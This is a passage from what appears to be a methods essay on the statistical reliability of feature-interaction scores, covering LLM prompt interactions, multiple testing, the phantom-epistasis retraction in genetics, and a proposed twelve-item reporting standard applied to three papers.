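### AND and OR interactions

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University defines interactions differently. An *AND interaction* contributes to the output only when all its words are present. Its effect is the discrete derivative at the empty coalition. In the three-feature example, the effects are 3 for {1,2}, 2 for {1,2,3} and 0 for everything else, which match the terms of the function. An *OR interaction* contributes when at least one of its words is present, as "terrible" and "awful" might in a negative review.

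Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, choose ten words from each prompt, leave the rest in place and compute the value function, the log-odds of a particular next token, for all 1,024 coalitions. This avoids subset-sampling error, but the result still depends on which ten words the analyst chose.

Interaction scores also depend on how the method divides the output between AND and OR. Suppose the output is 1 if either or both of two words are present, and 0 otherwise. A single OR interaction of 1 describes this output, and so do AND effects of +1 for each word and −1 for the pair. The method picks the description with the smallest sum of absolute effects, which here is the OR interaction. The effects reproduce the model's output on every masked input, as papers in this line of work stress, but they could reproduce random numbers equally well, because ten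 words allow about 2,000 interactions to fit only 1,024 outputs.

The empirical claim is that few interactions are large. Lou and colleagues find 50 to 150 salient interactions per prompt, and *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs* (2024) shows a similar pattern for OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Some of this sparsity arises because the method favors small total effects. Running the method on shuffled outputs would show how much.

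*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats an interaction as salient if its absolute effect is more than 10% of the largest in the same prompt. Every prompt therefore has at least one salient interaction, however weak its strongest effect is. The threshold does not account for error in the effects.

That error can be large for interactions among many words. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) warns that a little noise in the output can greatly distort these interactions, and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) gives the same warning for fine-tuned language models. Calculating an AND effect of order $s$ directly from the outputs requires adding and subtracting $2^s$ of them. If each output has independent noise with standard deviation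 $\sigma$, the effect has noise of $2^{s/2}\sigma$, which is $2\sigma$ for a pair and $32\sigma$ for ten words. A Fourier coefficient for ten words averages all 1,024 outputs, so its noise is $\sigma/32$. Kang and colleagues chose Fourier coefficients partly for this reason.

Lou and colleagues instead let the method remove a noise term of up to 1% of the difference between the outputs for the full and empty prompts. This leaves fewer effects in the list but gives no standard errors for those that remain.

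### Do the interactions carry over to other models and prompts?

Comparing models is the closest substitute for refitting, although different language models share much of their training data. Lou and colleagues gave the same prompt to pairs of models and called an interaction shared if it was salient in both with the same sign. Depending on the model, they found 2 to 22 shared interactions per prompt and 58 to 78 that were not shared. Two random sets of 80 interactions, drawn from about 2,000, would share one or two with the same sign, so 22 is far above chance but 2 is not. The fair baseline is somewhat higher, because salient interactions may tend to involve few words in any model, whatever the words are.

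Using 20 prompts per dataset, Lou and colleagues attribute 61% to 77% of the more advanced models' prediction score to shared interactions. They sum the effects within each group first, so positive and negative effects cancel. If the shared effects total +3 and the others are +10 and −9, the shared part is 3/(3+1), or 75%, although it makes up only 14% of the absolute effects.

Qin and colleagues kept the question and model fixed and changed only the surrounding formatting, such as capital letters and separators. In one example, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" lowered the interaction of "lay" and "eggs" only from 0.62 to 0.61, but lowered that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" from 0.52 to −0.06.

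When a new format changed the model's answer, about half of the salient interactions reversed their sign, as many as expected by chance. At most 7% kept both their sign and their approximate size. Most interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. Across 50 open models, interactions were more stable in larger and instruction-tuned models, and interactions among few words were more stable than those among many.

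Part of the instability may come from the method. Qin and colleagues include every interaction that is salient under either format, which favours those that one format happened to exaggerate, and the split between AND and OR interactions may differ between formats. Still, an interaction found in one version of a prompt is weak evidence about another version, let alone about a different sentence that contains the same words. Neither study tests whether interactions transfer between such sentences, and neither gives confidence intervals or multiple-testing corrections for individual interactions in its main results.

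### Testing a general claim about words

No single prompt can establish a claim like "negation interacts with the adjective it modifies", and averaging over prompts requires features that mean the same thing in each one. The analyst can create such features by assigning *roles* to tokens, such as "negating word" and "adjective that the negating word modifies". A written rule or a grammar parser should assign the roles before anyone computes a score.

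The expected sign of the interaction between "not" and an adjective is better defined as the opposite of the sign of the adjective's own effect. If the output is the log-odds of a positive review, "not" lowers the effect of "good" and raises the effect of "bad", so the raw interactions would partly cancel across prompts.

The analyst then computes scores for all the role pairs on one set of prompts and uses them to decide which pairs to test and which sign to claim for each. The test uses new prompts, and because the pair is already known, it needs only four versions of each: the full text, the text without the negating word, without the adjective, and without both. The discrete derivative of these four measures the pair's interaction in nearly complete text, avoiding the heavily masked inputs of SPEX. A test on 100 prompts takes 400 model calls.

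Suppose each of 100 confirmation prompts contributes one result, and the interaction has the claimed sign in 65 of them. If both signs were equally likely, the probability of a result at least this far from 50 in either direction (the p-value) would be about 0.0035. For a single role pair, this is significant at the 0.05 level. But if the analyst tested 20 role pairs on these prompts, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and the result is not significant. If the interaction had the claimed sign in 66 prompts, the p-value would be 0.0018 and the result would be significant.

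Decisions made before the confirmation test can therefore determine the outcome. If the first set of prompts had narrowed the 20 role pairs to five, the threshold would be 0.01 and 65 prompts would be enough. A one-sided test, which is legitimate if the analyst fixed the sign beforehand, gives a p-value of 0.0018 and passes even with 20 pairs. Choosing either option after seeing the 65 would invalidate the test. The sample is also small. If the true rate is 65%, a sample of 100 prompts will pass the two-sided Bonferroni test less than half the time, and an 80% chance of passing requires roughly 165.

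Extra versions of the same prompt don't enlarge the sample. With ten paraphrases of each of 100 prompts, the analyst might count 650 successes in 1,000 and calculate a p-value below $10^{-20}$. But if the paraphrases of a prompt always agree, there are only 100 independent results. The analyst should average the paraphrases first and count one sign per prompt. If the 100 prompts come from ten sentence templates, the template is the unit and the sample size is ten.

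The 95% interval for the rate in the example is about 55% to 74%, so the result doesn't show that the sign holds in at least 60% of prompts. It also doesn't show that grammar is responsible, because any two nearby words might interact in the same way. The analyst can test this with a control within each prompt. In "The film was not good but the music was lovely", the control is to compare the interaction of "not" and "good" with that of "not" and "lovely". The claim about modification requires the first interaction to be stronger across prompts, and the test of that difference also needs one result per prompt.

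## What a report of an interaction should contain

A report of an interaction must contain more than a small p-value and a replication in a second dataset. In 2014, a team of geneticists reported in *Nature* that many pairs of genetic variants interact in their effect on human gene activity. The team had corrected strictly for the number of tests and had replicated some of the interactions in other people, but it retracted the report seven years later.

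### Interactions that replicated and still failed

*Phantom epistasis between unlinked loci* (Hemani, Powell and colleagues, 2021) describes the original search. The team measured the activity of 7,339 genes in the blood of 846 people. For each gene, it tested every pair among 528,509 variants, about 10¹⁵ tests in all. It found 501 interactions with p-values below 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. If the test had been valid, fewer than one would have been expected by chance. The team then tested the 501 interactions in two other datasets with 2,131 people in total. Thirty passed a Bonferroni correction for 501 tests, compared with 0.05 expected by chance.

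Later that year, Wood, Tuke and colleagues (2014), in *Another explanation for apparent epistasis*, replicated many of the interactions again, using the whole genomes of 450 people. But in each case, a third variant in the new data could explain the entire interaction.

For example, suppose people carry an unmeasured variant Q exactly when they carry both of the measured variants A and B. Q raises a gene's activity by 1 unit, while A and B do nothing. The activity is 1 in people with both A and B and 0 in everyone else, so the discrete derivative for A and B is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Any new sample from the same population will show the same interaction, because its members inherited the same combinations. Adding Q to the model removes the interaction.

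The interaction between A and B belongs in a model that predicts gene activity from those two variants alone, because having both variants identifies the carriers of Q. But it does not show that A and B affect each other's action. *Imperfect Linkage Disequilibrium Generates Phantom Epistasis* (de los Campos, Sorensen and Toro, 2019) shows that such false interactions arise when all three variants are imperfectly correlated with one another.

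This explanation requires variants that people inherit together, and most of the 501 interactions joined variants on different chromosomes. Hemani and colleagues found another cause for those. When a causal variant has a large effect and the nearest measured variant is an imperfect substitute for it, some people with the same measured variant carry the causal one and others don't, so the model's errors form clusters instead of a bell curve. The interaction test assumes a bell curve, and the clusters can make its statistic too large. The measured variant may then appear to interact with an unrelated one on another chromosome. A strict threshold doesn't prevent this, because a broad search tends to select the places in the genome where the inflation is greatest.

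The 2014 report's 14 authors all accepted this new interpretation, and 13 agreed to the retraction, according to Hemani, Shakhbazov and colleagues (2021) in *Retraction Note*. Retraction Watch's *Authors — except one — retract 2014 Nature paper on genetics* (2021) quotes the senior author's view that the original interpretation was "no longer fully valid".

The retraction doesn't prove that all 501 interactions are false. When Hemani and colleagues simulated false interactions between variants on different chromosomes, few replicated in a second sample, and their directions matched no more often than chance, whereas those of the original interactions did match. The third-variant explanation accounts for replication more easily, but the team could not determine which of its findings were biological.

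Researchers can check whether a third variant explains an interaction before they publish it. *Genetic interactions affecting human gene expression identified by variance association mapping* reports such a check on 131 replicated interactions. Its researchers searched the sequenced genomes for nearby variants with effects of their own and added each one to the model. Only 57 interactions stayed significant. The check isn't conclusive. Ignatieva and Ferreira (2025) write in *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies* that there is still no reliable way to separate true from false interactions between nearby variants, and they propose a method that uses reconstructed genetic ancestry.

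The same error can occur in any dataset with a missing feature. In the French insurance data, brand B12 accounts for 64% of the new cars. Suppose that many of these were hire cars and that hire cars crash more often. The data have no column for hire cars, so a model would represent their extra risk as an interaction between vehicle age and brand. A second model trained on other policies would learn the same interaction, so testing on fresh data can expose a pattern that arose by chance but not one caused by a missing feature.

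### Existing checklists

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a treatment seems to work better in some patients than in others, which they call effect modification. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)*, provide a manual for judging such claims. For a randomised trial, a reviewer answers five core questions and then rates the claim's credibility on a scale from very low to high:

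- Did the investigators correctly predict the direction of the effect modification?
- Does earlier evidence support it?
- Does a statistical test make chance an unlikely explanation?
- Did the investigators test only a few candidates, or allow for the number they tested?
- Did they avoid arbitrary cut points for continuous variables?

All five questions apply to interaction scores. A machine-learning study can easily include a prediction of the direction, and the genetic simulations suggest that doing so can help expose artefacts.

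*REFORMS* (2023) offers a checklist of 32 items in eight modules for research based on machine learning. The published version, *REFORMS: Consensus-based recommendations for machine-learning-based science*, reports that nineteen researchers from several fields agreed on its content. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* explains that many studies don't make clear how uncertain a model's output is or define precisely what they are modelling. Reports of interaction scores often have the same problems because they omit the standard error and don't name the target.

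*Nature* published its own reporting form with the 2021 paper by Hemani and colleagues. The form requires authors to describe any correction for multiple comparisons, give effect sizes, and state whether their measurements came from distinct samples or from measuring the same sample repeatedly. For interaction scores, the last answer would show whether an analyst had treated 2,000 explained rows from one model as 2,000 repetitions of training.

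The 2026 software paper by Burk and colleagues is closer to the subject, although it covers the importance of features, alone or in groups, and not their interactions. Some of its advice is built into the software, which, for example, displays a warning when users apply its corrected test to fewer than ten resampled datasets. Burk and colleagues left out the intervals that the developers of one Shapley-based method had proposed, because nobody knows how often those intervals contain the true value.

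An analyst could complete ICEMAN, REFORMS and *Nature*'s form without naming the interaction index, the method of removing features or the number of sampled coalitions. None of the three requires a test of the whole procedure on data without interactions.

### A proposed standard

A full report of an interaction should contain twelve items.

1. *The target.* The analyst should state whether the score describes one prediction, one model, the learner or the data-generating process. The other items depend on this choice. Refits, for example, are essential for a claim about the learner but unnecessary for one about a single model. A claim that two features affect each other's action in the world needs evidence beyond all four targets, because a missing feature can produce the same score.
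2. *The index, value function and removal method.* Together these define the quantity that the analyst estimates. Without them, a reader can't tell whether two conflicting scores disagree about the model or measure different things.
3. *The output scale.* Two features can interact on the probability scale and not on the log-odds scale. If the score measures prediction error, the analyst should name the error measure.
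4. *The candidate family and search rule.* The family includes every interaction the analyst could have reported under any model, setting or order tried. A reader needs its size to check a correction, and needs the rule to know why some interactions appear and others don't.
5. *The evaluation budget and standard error.* The budget is the number of coalitions, explained rows and background rows. The standard error shows whether the gap between two ranks is larger than the error in calculating them.
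6. *Seeds and refits.* The analyst should give their number, what changed in each one and how much the scores varied. Otherwise, readers may mistake a precise description of one model for a stable result.
7. *The null hypothesis and strength floor.* A flexible model has some interaction on almost every pair, so rejecting "exactly zero" says little. The analyst should explain why the floor matters in the application and when they chose it.
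8. *The correction.* The report should name the error rate, its level and the number of tests it covers. A 5% false discovery rate and a 5% family-wise error rate allow very different lists.
9. *Adjusted intervals.* Selection exaggerates the strongest scores, and ordinary intervals for them miss the true values too often. Someone planning a follow-up study needs a realistic range of sizes.
10. *The result on fresh data.* This should include the size and sign of every interaction that the analyst tested again, including those that failed. It should also describe the source of the data, because a random split is a weaker test than data from another year or place.
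11. *The result on data with no interactions.* The analyst should run the whole procedure, including any tuning and selection, on simulated outcomes with only main effects. The length of the resulting lists shows how many interactions the procedure invents.
12. *All the scores, including those not selected.* With the complete list and the code, a reader can apply another correction or floor and see which interactions narrowly missed the cutoff.

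The analyst should choose the candidate family, null hypothesis, floor and correction before looking at the fresh data. A dated file in a public repository is enough to prove that the choices came first.

To test the procedure on data without interactions, the analyst can simulate outcomes from an additive model, as in Friedman and Popescu's refit test. This keeps the real features and their correlations, which invented datasets often lack. If the procedure reports no interaction in any of 20 simulated datasets, the 95% upper limit for its false-positive rate is still 14%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 datasets with no reported interactions.

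The genetics case calls for another version of this test because its problem came from unmeasured variants. The analyst can simulate outcomes from an additive model of all the features and hide an important one from the learner, such as the bonus-malus rating in the insurance data. The simulated outcomes have no interactions among the nine rating factors, so any interaction that replicates among the other eight comes from the missing rating or from the learner. Hemani and colleagues similarly simulated large additive effects from causal variants that their test did not include. The test can't rule out a missing feature in a real dataset, but it shows how large an artefact a plausible one could cause.

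### A lighter level for exploratory lists

Many analysts only want a list of interactions to investigate, and requiring all twelve items would discourage them from publishing one. An exploratory list needs items 1 to 5 and 12: the target, the definition of the score, the output scale, the candidate family, the evaluation budget with its standard error, and all the scores. It should also state plainly that nobody has yet tested whether the interactions recur.

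The wording of a claim should determine which level applies. *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics*, a plan for a survey of cancer trials, sorts reports into four groups, from no claim to a strong claim of effect modification, based on whether a claim appears in the abstract, how strongly the authors word it and whether they add a caution. Reports of feature interactions can be classified the same way. "These pairs had the highest scores" is an exploratory statement. An abstract that reports an interaction between body mass index and triglycerides makes a claim, and it should meet the full standard even if the discussion calls the analysis exploratory.

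### Three papers marked against the standard

The table shows what information the Diamond preprint, the February 2025 version of iLOCO and the LENS paper give about their real-data results. "Yes" means the paper gives the information, not that its method works. Information only in an appendix or in the code doesn't count, because most readers won't find it there.

| Item | Diamond | iLOCO | LENS |
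|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Target | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Index, value function, removal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Output scale | Partly | No | Yes |
| 4. Candidate family and search rule | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| 5. Budget and standard error | No | Yes | Partly |
| 6. Seeds and refits | Partly | No | Yes |
| 7. Null hypothesis and floor | Partly: no floor | Partly: no floor | Yes |
| 8. Correction | Yes | No | Yes |
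| 9. Adjusted intervals | No | Partly | No |
| 10. Fresh data | No | No | Yes: random split |
| 11. Data with no interactions | No | No | Partly: invented data only |
| 12. All scores | Partly | Partly | Yes |

LENS scores highest, with nine items reported in full, partly because it was designed around two things the standard requires: a strength floor and a test on fresh data. The marks measure how well a reader can check each paper, so they do not rank the methods.

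Chen and colleagues describe Diamond as a way to interpret a fitted model, but they define a false discovery by whether an interaction adds information about the real outcome, which is a different target. They ran most of the real-data analyses with six types of model and 20 random seeds, and the main text doesn't explain how they combined the 20 runs into one false discovery rate per pair. With one type of neural network, all but one of the fruit-fly interactions had the same rate, so the rates couldn't be used to choose a meaningful top five.

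Chen and colleagues looked for support in the literature instead of testing their interactions on new data. Some of the support they found is relevant, such as evidence that mortality has a nonlinear association with the ratio of urea nitrogen to creatinine in the blood. If mortality is high when the ratio is either low or high, the effects of the two measurements can't simply add up. But the cited study didn't test Diamond's score, and Chen and colleagues searched the literature starting from pairs that Diamond had already selected.

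*iLOCO* defines its target precisely but doesn't always interpret its intervals as intervals for that target. In the car data, "4 people" and "low safety" had a high score and an interval that included zero. The paper concludes that the combination matters for some cars and not for others. But the interval describes uncertainty about an average over cars. A wide interval doesn't show which cars differ, or whether the interaction is real for any of them. The main text also doesn't name the error measure for the two case studies, so a reader can't tell what a score of 0.01 means.

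The main gap in the LENS paper is its lack of confidence intervals. Gao and Sun give the range of each replication ratio over five splits of the data, such as 47% to 145% for vehicle age × fuel type. These ranges are informative, but they are not confidence intervals, because the splits share many policies.

An adjusted interval for two fixed models would be easy to calculate. After selecting 12 of 36 pairs, its half-width is 2.4 standard errors. For vehicle age × brand in the first split, the reproduced strength is 0.118 with a standard error of 0.0002, so the interval is about 0.1175 to 0.1185. But an insurer who plans to retrain needs an interval for the learner, and five overlapping splits are too few for a good one.

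Gao and Sun tested LENS on data with no interactions, but those datasets had normally distributed features and little resemblance to insurance policies. Simulating claims from an additive model of the real policies would test LENS on more realistic data that also has no interactions. One LENS run on the insurance data takes between 3.3 and 4.5 minutes, so 20 simulated datasets would take at most an hour and a half on the same hardware.

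### Cost, box-ticking and single decisions

Most of the twelve items take only a few lines to report, because the analyst already knows the scale, the number of candidates and the settings. Releasing all the scores means uploading one file. Refits, fresh data and simulated data take much more work, but only a confirmed claim needs them. When retraining is impossible, as with most large language models, the analyst can name the fixed model as the target and mark the refits "not applicable". The claim must then be limited to that model.

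Setting data aside means missing some interactions, though perhaps fewer than it seems. Gao and Sun note that the part of the data used for the final test can be much smaller than the two parts used for training. When each model had only 20,000 policies, 73% of the pairs that LENS kept were also on the list from the full data. In every split, an additive model predicted claims better with only the pairs on the shorter list than with all 36. So even a small dataset can support a short list of confirmed interactions, which can be more useful than the full set of scores.

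Box-ticking is a more serious concern. The retracted genetics report would have earned a "yes" for its candidate family, its correction and its fresh data. A false statement can also earn a "yes", as when *iLOCO* says its cocktail intervals control the false coverage rate without giving the rule used to select the 40 pairs. The items therefore call for numbers and files wherever possible. A reader who has all 19,900 cocktail scores and their standard errors can recalculate the intervals without relying on the paper's description.

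Nobody should add up the marks and treat the total as a measure of whether a claim is true. With ICEMAN, reviewers avoid this by making an overall judgment after they answer the questions. Its developers tested it with 17 potential users and made it easier to use as a result, but that doesn't show that claims with high ratings replicate more often. The proposed standard also needs evidence about replication. Researchers could mark a set of published interactions before trying to replicate them, then compare the replication rates of well and poorly reported claims.

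Some explanations make no claim about a population. For example, a rejected loan applicant may only want to know why the bank's model rejected that application. Refits, fresh data and the false discovery rate over repeated studies are irrelevant to that question, so an exploratory report with a standard error is enough. If the software evaluated every coalition exactly, using a fixed set of background rows, the report doesn't need the standard error either.

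The applicant still needs to know which value function and output scale the bank used, because another choice could produce a different explanation. If the software sampled the coalitions, the bank should also check that the same interactions rank highest in a second run. It can then report that income and existing debt interacted in this decision, but not that they interact in lending generally or will still interact in next year's model.
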